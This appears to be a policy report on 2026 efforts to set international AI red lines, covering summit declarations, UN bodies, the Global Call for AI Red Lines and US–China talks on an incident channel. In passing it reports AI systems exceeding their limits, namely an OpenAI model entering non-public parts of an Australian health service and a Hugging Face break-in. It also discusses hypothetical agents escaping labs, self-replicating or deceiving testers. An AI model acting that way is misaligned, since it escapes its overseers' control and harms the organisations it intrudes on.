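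In mid-November 2026, an article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and others may see the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The article doesn't call for slower development. Wang told The Guardian that neither government looks ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

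## Red lines at the AI summits and the United Nations

By 2026 the Chinese government had included loss of control in its guidance, but a red line restrains both China and the United States only if both accept it. They have had several chances to do so at multilateral meetings since late 2023.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, just after the scientists met at Ditchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or problems of control. The signatories did not agree to limit any model, and promised only to study the risks together, write national safety policies that could differ, and meet again.

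Thresholds first appeared at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier models must not cross without effective safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. The ministers listed AI that replicates "without explicit human approval or permission" among the severe risks. Ten weeks earlier, the Beijing scientists had ruled out AI copying itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

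No other text that governments signed at these summits comes as close to the scientists' wording. But the ministers wrote of "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term that American model testers were already using in 2023, so they had another possible source. The United States signed, while China, whose officials had heard the scientists present the red lines in person, sent a delegation but did not sign. (The Seoul text that came up in Lima was a different one, from a meeting on military AI that September.)

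Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, also told the ministers' session that the world urgently needed agreed red lines, and he mentioned the Beijing list's lines on deception and replication. He wanted testing in every hub of frontier development, including China, and agreed responses when a model crosses a threshold, such as human oversight until its developer proves it safe. The ministers had probably settled the wording of their statement before he spoke, since they published it at the same summit.

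At the Seoul summit, companies went further than ministers by promising to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "deemed intolerable". Twenty have now signed the commitment. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, was one of the first, although the Chinese government did not accept the idea of thresholds at the summit.

In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They praised the earlier safety summits and noted the companies' voluntary promises, but published none of the thresholds that the Seoul signatories had promised to propose. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and the British government complained that the text did too little on national security and global governance.

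A year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which calls for secure, trustworthy and robust AI but sets no thresholds or red lines. Loss of control came up mainly at side events. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a side session at which Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, preferred a common system for reporting AI incidents, which might grow into an international response centre.

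| Text | United States | China | Thresholds or red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | None |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | A promise to identify thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |

The United States and China have signed the same summit text only when it set no limits. Four summits are too few to prove much, especially since the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. The way the summits are run also made it easy to drop a subject. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* criticises their informal structure, in which the host sets the agenda and an ad hoc secretariat does the work. France wanted to discuss investment and inclusion, India wanted to discuss development, and nobody was responsible for asking the Seoul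 signatories for their proposals.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, tried to revive the idea by launching the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its signatories, who include more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, urged governments to agree on red lines "by the end of 2026" and to make them operational, with robust enforcement.

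The organisers chose the deadline partly because of a forecasting exercise that Google DeepMind published in 2024. In it, experts thought AI might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, and their median forecast was 2027.

Many of the signatories come from the scientists' dialogues, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* also lists Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, and Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals, but no leading American developer signed as a company. Zhipu signed as a company under its international name, Z.ai. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, appears alongside advisers to the Chinese government. Beijing would be unlikely to accept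 that in an official text, which suggests that the Chinese signatories had some freedom to sign for themselves.

The Call contains no specific red lines. The organisers write on the campaign's website that scientists and diplomats will have to define them in talks. They give examples there, divided into limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI systems behave.

- The uses include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, weapons that kill without human control, mass surveillance, and AI that pretends to be a person.
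- The behaviours include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, attacking infrastructure, and replication.
- A further line would forbid any system that its operators can't immediately switch off after losing control of it.

The replication example revises the Beijing line. It would ban systems able to replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The word "significantly" would exempt small self-repairs, though someone would still have to define it. The organisers also dropped the Beijing line's requirement for human "assistance", so human authorisation would be enough even if an AI did all the research.

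The OECD article suggests that experts define vague lines by first describing a case that is clearly acceptable and one that is clearly not, then working through cases in between until little ambiguity remains. It proposes defining power seeking as an action that gives an AI system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This improves on the Beijing word "unduly" because a tester could try to measure it, but it would probably also catch an agent that buys extra computing time because its user asked it to finish sooner. A harder problem is proving that a system will stay within such lines. The article says of developers of today's language models that "probably they cannot" do so.

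For enforcement, the organisers want a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that checks compliance. They cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which middle powers and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. That precedent fits AI less well because many countries used landmines, so a ban without the great powers still removed a lot of them, whereas a few companies in two countries build most of the strongest AI models.

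### A ban on superintelligence

A month later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much blunter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed it. Otto recalls in CyberScoop that AI companies ignored the institute's 2023 call for a pause. By February 2026, according to Tallinn, the new statement had about 130,000 signatures.

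Yao and Zhang had now signed a call to ban research aimed at building superintelligence, whereas the Beijing list ruled out only particular abilities. The ban is the strongest restriction on AI development that prominent Chinese scientists have publicly endorsed alongside Western ones. Their support is weaker evidence of their government's position, because China may not be racing to build superintelligence, in which case the ban would mostly restrain American companies.

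### Geneva, July 2026

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI collects evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states invited.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American government took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty.

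Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, warned against a race to the bottom in which "technological advances are pursued at any cost". The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) gives his speech in full. He called for policy based on independent evidence. His examples of danger were harm to children, attacks on power grids, rising energy use and unpaid artists. He did not mention red lines, thresholds or AI that escapes control, but he said recent developments in frontier AI had shown that governments need to share information quickly.

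Tanner and colleagues report what China did around the Dialogue, though they do not summarise a Chinese speech from it. That week in Geneva, the state-affiliated institute CAICT invited organisations worldwide to pool their tools for evaluating models. Ten days later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues see these moves as part of an attempt to build an alternative structure for governing AI. China therefore mostly offered help and membership, though an evaluation network might one day test models for dangerous abilities.

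That offer suited its audience. Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions aren't a representative survey, and a government that ranks capacity first may still care about safety. But the ranking makes sense, because most governments have no frontier developer to restrain and fear being left behind. According to the UN panel's report, the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, had made a similar point in New Delhi, saying that small states can't dictate the rules for systems that others build.

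The same figures make the vote for red lines less important, because an agreement among every country except the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of that computing power. Those countries could still keep unsafe models out of their markets, as the scientists suggested in Beijing, but they would have to value safety enough to go without those models.

Bengio is the most direct link between the scientists' dialogues and the UN. He co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and both signed the Global Call. The panel reported that methods for reliably controlling AI agents lag behind the agents' abilities. However, the co-chairs refused to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Their refusal probably protects the panel's standing with governments that disagree, but it also means the scientist best placed to put red lines before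 the UN has decided not to do so through the panel.

### The Security Council and the leaders' call

By September, incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face had made loss of control a topic for heads of government. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. On 21 September, leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France was not among them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

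France instead used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on 23 September, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France had to show that AI belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to knowledge they could use for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. France therefore relied on the risk of misuse to get loss of control onto the agenda, which counts against the idea that loss of control is the easier subject for governments.

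The American and Chinese representatives disagreed more about who should make the rules than about which danger was worst. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China has asked for the UN to lead on AI since at least the Geneva talks of 2024.

### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), the body would write industry-wide containment standards and keep a register of significant security incidents, which it should eventually make public. Developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks and accept independent oversight.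 The scientists wanted developers to adopt strict containment immediately while governments worked on more formal arrangements.

This is a narrower request than a list of red lines. It concerns how developers test a model, and would allow a model with very dangerous abilities as long as it stayed contained. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped draft the letter, told the Canadian news site BetaKit that the drafters had consulted people in both AI and computer security. The narrower aim may have helped attract security researchers who have no view on superintelligence.

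It's unclear whether any scientist working in China signed the letter. The signatories include nearly 70 Canadians, but neither BetaKit nor Reuters mentions anyone from China. The letter is therefore good evidence of alarm among scientists in general, but it adds nothing to the evidence of agreement between Americans and Chinese.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has blamed the incidents mainly on poor engineering. His objection is weaker against it than against a ban on superintelligence, because better containment would also help with poor engineering. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" with powers over testing and release, which is close to what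 the scientists wanted.

### Why Washington refuses global rules

Kratsios gave the administration's reasons most fully in an earlier speech to the Security Council, two days after the launch of the Global Call. He rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He trusted sovereign nations over bureaucratic management, and he said "so-called existential risk" was among the ideological fixations that hold back progress. Vance had given another reason in Paris, when he warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. Trump's position in 2026, including at Shenzhen, has been that America must win.

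The worry about bureaucracy has some basis. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for renewable power in every AI data centre by 2030, guaranteed access for developing countries, a child safety pledge and controls on autonomous weapons. An American official could reasonably expect a UN regulator to spend little of its time on models that copy themselves, especially given the ranking of capacity-building above safety. But this is an objection to one venue, and it doesn't explain why the United States couldn't accept a single narrow limit with inspections, as it did when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

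The administration also avoids binding rules at home, so foreign involvement can't be its only objection. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but rules out any compulsory licence. In September, six American technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on safety measures with no formal enforcement. The scientists in Venice had wanted governments to require registration and proof of safety.

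The United States does cooperate with countries it chooses. In June it signed a joint statement on AI opportunities with 34 other nations, and in October it stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. But it refuses rules that China and the UN would help write. The remark about "so-called existential risk" is the more serious obstacle, because an administration that doubts the danger has little reason to accept limits from anyone.

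### What became of the deadline

The organisers of the Global Call had proposed a path to an agreement by the end of 2026, but none of its steps went as they had hoped.

| Step the organisers proposed | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| States endorse a few red lines in New Delhi in February | A declaration with no red lines |
| The UN panel writes a brief on verifiable red lines | A brief on AI agents and misalignment, after the Hugging Face break-in |
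| The Geneva Dialogue leads to an agreed list | No agreed list, and a second session due in May 2027 |
| A UN resolution or a ministers' statement opens treaty talks | A leaders' call for human control, with no talks on thresholds |

AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September, recalled the campaigners' deadline and welcomed the leaders' call, which more than 27 heads of state and government had signed by then. It still had to ask governments to open negotiations on thresholds. Its most specific request was a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI that improves itself, because companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The Beijing Academy of AI and Zhipu had backed the Global Call, but neither had joined this statement by 28 September. It was a quick statement with few signatories, so their absence may mean nothing.

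The organisers report more encouraging results from their workshops with diplomats, where six dangers came up every time, including loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction and harm to children. The organisers ran the workshops and their own examples cover much the same ground, so they overstate the case when they call this convergence independent. They don't name the American or Chinese government among the participants. They also count Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with what Kratsios told the Security Council.

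New promises in November were again voluntary or general. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its supporters to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and refers to the Seoul commitments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, which helped launch the Global Call, said the text lacks teeth.

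Two weeks later, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. However, the summit's call to action was about investment in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and may have picked the part Beijing likes best, but the emphasis matches the governments' ranking in Geneva.

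States have therefore committed to very little of the scientists' list. The Seoul ministers came closest when they promised thresholds, but they did not deliver them. Governments' binding prohibitions mostly cover uses of AI, such as the social scoring and manipulation that the EU's AI Act forbids. No international agreement that binds either the United States or China limits AI that copies itself, improves itself or deceives its testers. If states meet Guterres's new deadline, they will have a framework in November 2027, almost a year after the Global Call's deadline.

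## The US–China summits of 2026: a slowdown refused, an incident channel agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about AI incidents. Twelve days before the Washington meeting, the head of an American AI company had asked for much more, a worldwide slowdown that would include China, but both governments rejected it. The slowdown and the warnings were both responses to the risk that AI might slip out of human control.

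### Beijing in May

Trump's state visit of 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). It took place amid several disputes between the two countries. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil, and on three Chinese firms whose satellite imagery had helped Iran strike American forces. A White House memo by Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

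The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented Trump's Beijing visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Fudan, a Chinese state university, credits the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks. Specialists in DigiChina's Stanford-based forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less confident about the new channels for dialogue the leaders had announced. Still, the September talks seem to have grown out of the visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026).

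### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that developers slow the rate at which models improve, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He did not call for a stop, and he expected that progress would "still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) names loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption as the main risks of AI. Amodei had long hoped that a careful company could succeed commercially and so push its rivals to compete on safety, but he no longer thought this was enough, partly because AI had been advancing so quickly since about the summer.

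*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports the Anthropic CEO's prediction that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He accepted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed his essay, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

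In the same essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop buyers there from evading the ban by smuggling chips or using foreign data centres remotely. He therefore warned of all three dangers at once: AI escaping control, criminals misusing it and a rival state getting ahead.

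One reason to combine chip controls with a slowdown is that a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down without being overtaken, so the controls would give American companies time to be careful. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, under some conditions the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. Tighter controls would make that race harder for the follower to win.

But tighter chip controls also make the bargain worse for the follower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American models are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and both countries agree to make only six months' worth of normal progress in the next year. If both do so, the gap stays at eight months. If tighter chip controls mean that Chinese companies manage only four months' worth, the gap grows to ten, and China has fallen further behind after agreeing to slow down. It might still accept if it thought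 the danger was large enough, but an offer of chips in exchange for restraint, which Amodei's plan excluded, would have been easier to accept.

### How China answered

Asked about the essay on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry also criticised the essay. The state-run Global Times conceded that the essay might look like it was about global safety, but called it "in essence, a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", packed with provisions to contain China.

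None of these replies, as reported, denies that people could lose control of AI. Guo objected to confrontation, and the newspaper objected to the demands about chips. On the day Guo spoke, China's standards committee released version 3.0 of its safety framework, with its warnings about models that deceive their testers. Most likely, Beijing rejected the conditions and the person proposing them but took the danger more seriously than "fearmongering" suggests.

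The timing did not help Amodei. Castillo and Chan report that a few days earlier the FBI, the National Security Agency and America's cybersecurity agency had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts at distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said distillation was common practice and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Anthropic's Claude was one of the models allegedly copied. Chinese companies were also selling models that were often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, as capable. Chinese officials could therefore see Amodei as a competitor in a trade dispute, even if he was sincere about the risk.

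Chinese executives and researchers were less hostile than the newspaper but did not support a slowdown either. Huawei's Eric Xu doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers Americans were debating. Sun Chenghao and Dong, both at Tsinghua, focused on lists of shared risks and on common tests, which would let researchers cooperate without settling how fast either country should move.

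Lizzi Lee of the US-based Asia Society summed up Beijing's problem when she asked, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei could answer that it looks like arms control, in which rivals limit a weapon while still distrusting each other. But arms control usually limits both sides, and the chip rules limit only China.

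### Why Trump refused

On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development. He said America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". That month he also called fears of AI a hoax, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), and told the United Nations that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it.

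A few hours before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The threat of prosecution by the US Department of Justice might deter a criminal or a careless company, but nobody can prosecute an AI agent, and a prosecution would come after the harm.

Trump's claim about China was partly right. Xi talked much more than Trump about keeping AI under control, but there is no public sign that Xi asked for a limit on what either country could build. China's official plans still put development first. Each leader would have had to slow his own companies to accept Amodei's proposal, and neither wanted to.

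If the two governments had shared a fear of losing control of AI and only distrusted each other, their main objection to a slowdown should have been that they couldn't check whether the other side had slowed down. Neither relied on that objection in these replies. Trump argued that America should win, and Beijing argued that Amodei wanted China to lose. Amodei's proposal had tied a slowdown to beating China by pairing it with chip controls, but Trump would probably have said the same about a slowdown without them.

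### The talks in New York

Four days before the summit, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. According to the Al Jazeera report *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), the top item was a trade truce that capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20% and was due to expire on 10 November. The United States also wanted China to restore supplies of rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals. AI was also on the agenda.

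China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic talks in some detail but gives AI one short sentence, which mentions that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". But Bessent focused on setting up a channel for serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats.

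Security officials and diplomats led the delegations in Geneva in 2024, where the Chinese side brought up chips and the Americans refused to negotiate on them. In 2026, the lead negotiators were economic officials whose job was to make deals. This may have made agreement easier, since they could offer each other concessions in several areas at once and both leaders trusted them with the summit. But an AI channel that began as one item in a trade negotiation could suffer when the trade talks go badly, which is when the two sides would most need it.

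### What Xi asked for in Washington

Before the private talks on 24 September, Xi said publicly that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

According to China's account of the private meeting, which Stan quotes, Xi said that the two sides could continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". He then said that "AI must be kept under human control". According to the same account, Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so this is China's version of Trump's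 remarks, and it is hard to reconcile with his post from earlier that day.

Xi's wording counts against the idea that only loss of control can bring rivals together. He proposed working jointly to prevent misuse, but presented human control as a principle that everyone should respect, with no joint task attached. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi summarised the result for reporters two days later, he said both leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xinhua's report does not mention human control.

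"Abuse" ordinarily means misuse by criminals, and that reading fits the rest of the evidence from 2026, including the London meeting of scientists that April. A defender of the argument could reply that the word is broad and might include a company carelessly releasing a dangerous model, or a poorly supervised agent doing damage. The phrase may also be a standard formula that Chinese officials repeat without thinking about which risk it covers. Still, rivals seem able to call misuse a shared problem at least as easily as loss of control when neither government is the wrongdoer.

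Agreement on misuse has its own difficulty, because each government may think the other is responsible for it. Days before the summit, American agencies had accused Chinese companies of stealing from American models, and China's minister of state security had warned about the use of American models in cyberattacks. Both governments can easily accept the phrase "jointly prevent misuse" as long as they don't have to specify whose misuse it means.

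### Two versions of one agreement

The governments published separate texts on 26 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the White House issued *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text's passage on AI in full.

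| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
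| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

Apart from the name, the two texts are nearly identical, which suggests that officials had agreed on the wording beforehand. That is better preparation than in 2024, when the two governments left Geneva with separate complaints.

The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout on the same day. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Perhaps Xi accepted it only for American documents, or perhaps the Chinese side saw no need to contradict Trump in the room. The difference matters a little because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and a channel limited to such systems would cover nothing that exists. Trump means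 AI in general, so the two texts probably describe the same channel, but an official reading them in a few years might not know that.

The phrase "risks and benefits" is vague enough to suit the negotiators, which makes it of little use to anyone else. An American official can take "risks" to mean stolen technology, a Chinese official can take it to mean political rumours, and a scientist can take it to mean an agent that copies itself. Neither text names loss of control, misuse, a threshold or a test, so the two sides have agreed to talk without settling the subject.

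Kratsios then set a limit on the talks, repeating the warning against global governance that he had given the Security Council and writing that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The administration has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. A dialogue between two countries is not obviously global governance, but his warning makes it less likely that the talks will lead to common limits that other countries could join.

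CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), written as the summit ended, noted the lack of a formal AI agreement and argued that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first crisis. That is a fair defence of a vague dialogue, provided the meetings take place regularly, since officials who already know each other will find it easier to interpret a bad message.

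### What the incident channel might cover

Reporters have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. The White House did not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent gave slightly more detail on 10 November, saying that either government should be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. A week later there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, what would require an alert, or what the other side should do after receiving one.

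The channel's value would depend mostly on its threshold. The table applies two possible thresholds, the American proposal from September and Bessent's description from November, to four events. Only the first event is real.

| Event | A national security threat? | A serious incident involving a country's own model? |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during training | Probably not | Perhaps, but China is not affected |
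| An agent escapes from an American laboratory and reaches a Chinese power company | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals use a Chinese open model to attack American hospitals | Possibly | Only if misuse counts |
| A model copies itself inside a sealed test | Probably not | Unclear |

In the first case, OpenAI reported that the intrusion took place in June 2026 and that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The case shows how a model can exceed its limits and reach a foreign government's computers without causing what either superpower would call a crisis. Reporting such cases lets the other side learn from them, but if everyone reports them, the officials on duty may stop paying attention.

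The fourth case, a model copying itself in a sealed test, is the one the scientists wrote a red line about in Beijing. It would probably not reach either threshold, because it hasn't harmed anyone. It would still be the most valuable case to share, because the same thing may happen outside the test. But to a negotiator, it is also a secret about what an unreleased model can do.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to warn each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could hinder even these.

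The channel also depends on each government knowing about an incident, since it cannot report an accident that a laboratory hides from it. American companies have disclosed several of their own incidents, but American rules do not require them to show the government a model before release. Chinese regulators have more power over their companies, though it was an American firm that reported the misbehaviour of Moonshot's model in 2026. Without national authorities like those the scientists proposed in Venice, each government would have to rely on whatever its companies chose to tell it.

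A warning also has to be believable. Suppose that Chinese engineers find an American agent inside a port's control system, and Washington calls to say that it escaped by accident. The call could prevent retaliation if the agent really escaped, but a government that had ordered the intrusion would make the same call. China could better judge the claim if the Americans also sent the company's name, the agent's logs and instructions for shutting the agent down, since a spy agency would be reluctant to hand those over. A useful agreement would therefore specify what an alert must include as well as when to send one.

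The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. This is separate from the AI channel. The texts don't specify which channel to use if an AI agent attacks a military network.

### Shenzhen in November

Bessent described his hopes for the next meeting in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to keep competing on AI.

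This was the closest a senior member of the Trump administration had come to the scientists' agenda in the official talks with China. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists had asked developers to show before release that their models would not cross the red lines. Bessent offered much less, an exchange of methods that each country would be free to use or not. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not include these subjects, so it is unclear whether China had accepted them.

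Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi appealed for cooperation on AI, and Trump again rejected global rules. Bessent reported a new understanding that humans would take part in major military decisions.

If the understanding goes no further than Bessent's description, it is wider than the 2024 promise in Lima but weaker. The Lima promise covered one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, and required human control over it. The Shenzhen understanding covers any "major" military decision but calls only for a human to take part, which is possible without controlling the decision. If an AI system proposes 300 targets and an officer has one hour to approve them, the officer has twelve seconds for each and will probably accept nearly all of them. A human has then taken part in the decision, but the AI has in practice made it.

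Each government can also decide for itself which decisions are major. An air strike would probably qualify, but an automatic response to a cyberattack might not, even though experts in the unofficial security talks consider such a response a likely trigger for an accidental crisis. Like the Lima sentence, the understanding leaves out AI systems that act without anyone having delegated anything to them. A treasury secretary now reports on military AI, which is another sign of how much of the relationship economic officials handle.

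It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. The Korea Times had taken the September text to refer to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, so the two sides may have counted the summit, or talks among officials around it, as the promised exchange. If they did, the dialogue has not yet become the regular meeting of specialists that Kelly and colleagues wanted. When the leaders met, the governments had also not publicly settled how the incident channel would be staffed or what the threshold for an alert would be.

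### The slowdown returns as an American proposal

Amodei continued to argue for pacing after September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses a sequel that set out principles for legislation. They include risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-level access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz also describes voluntary steps by Anthropic and interest in pacing at OpenAI.

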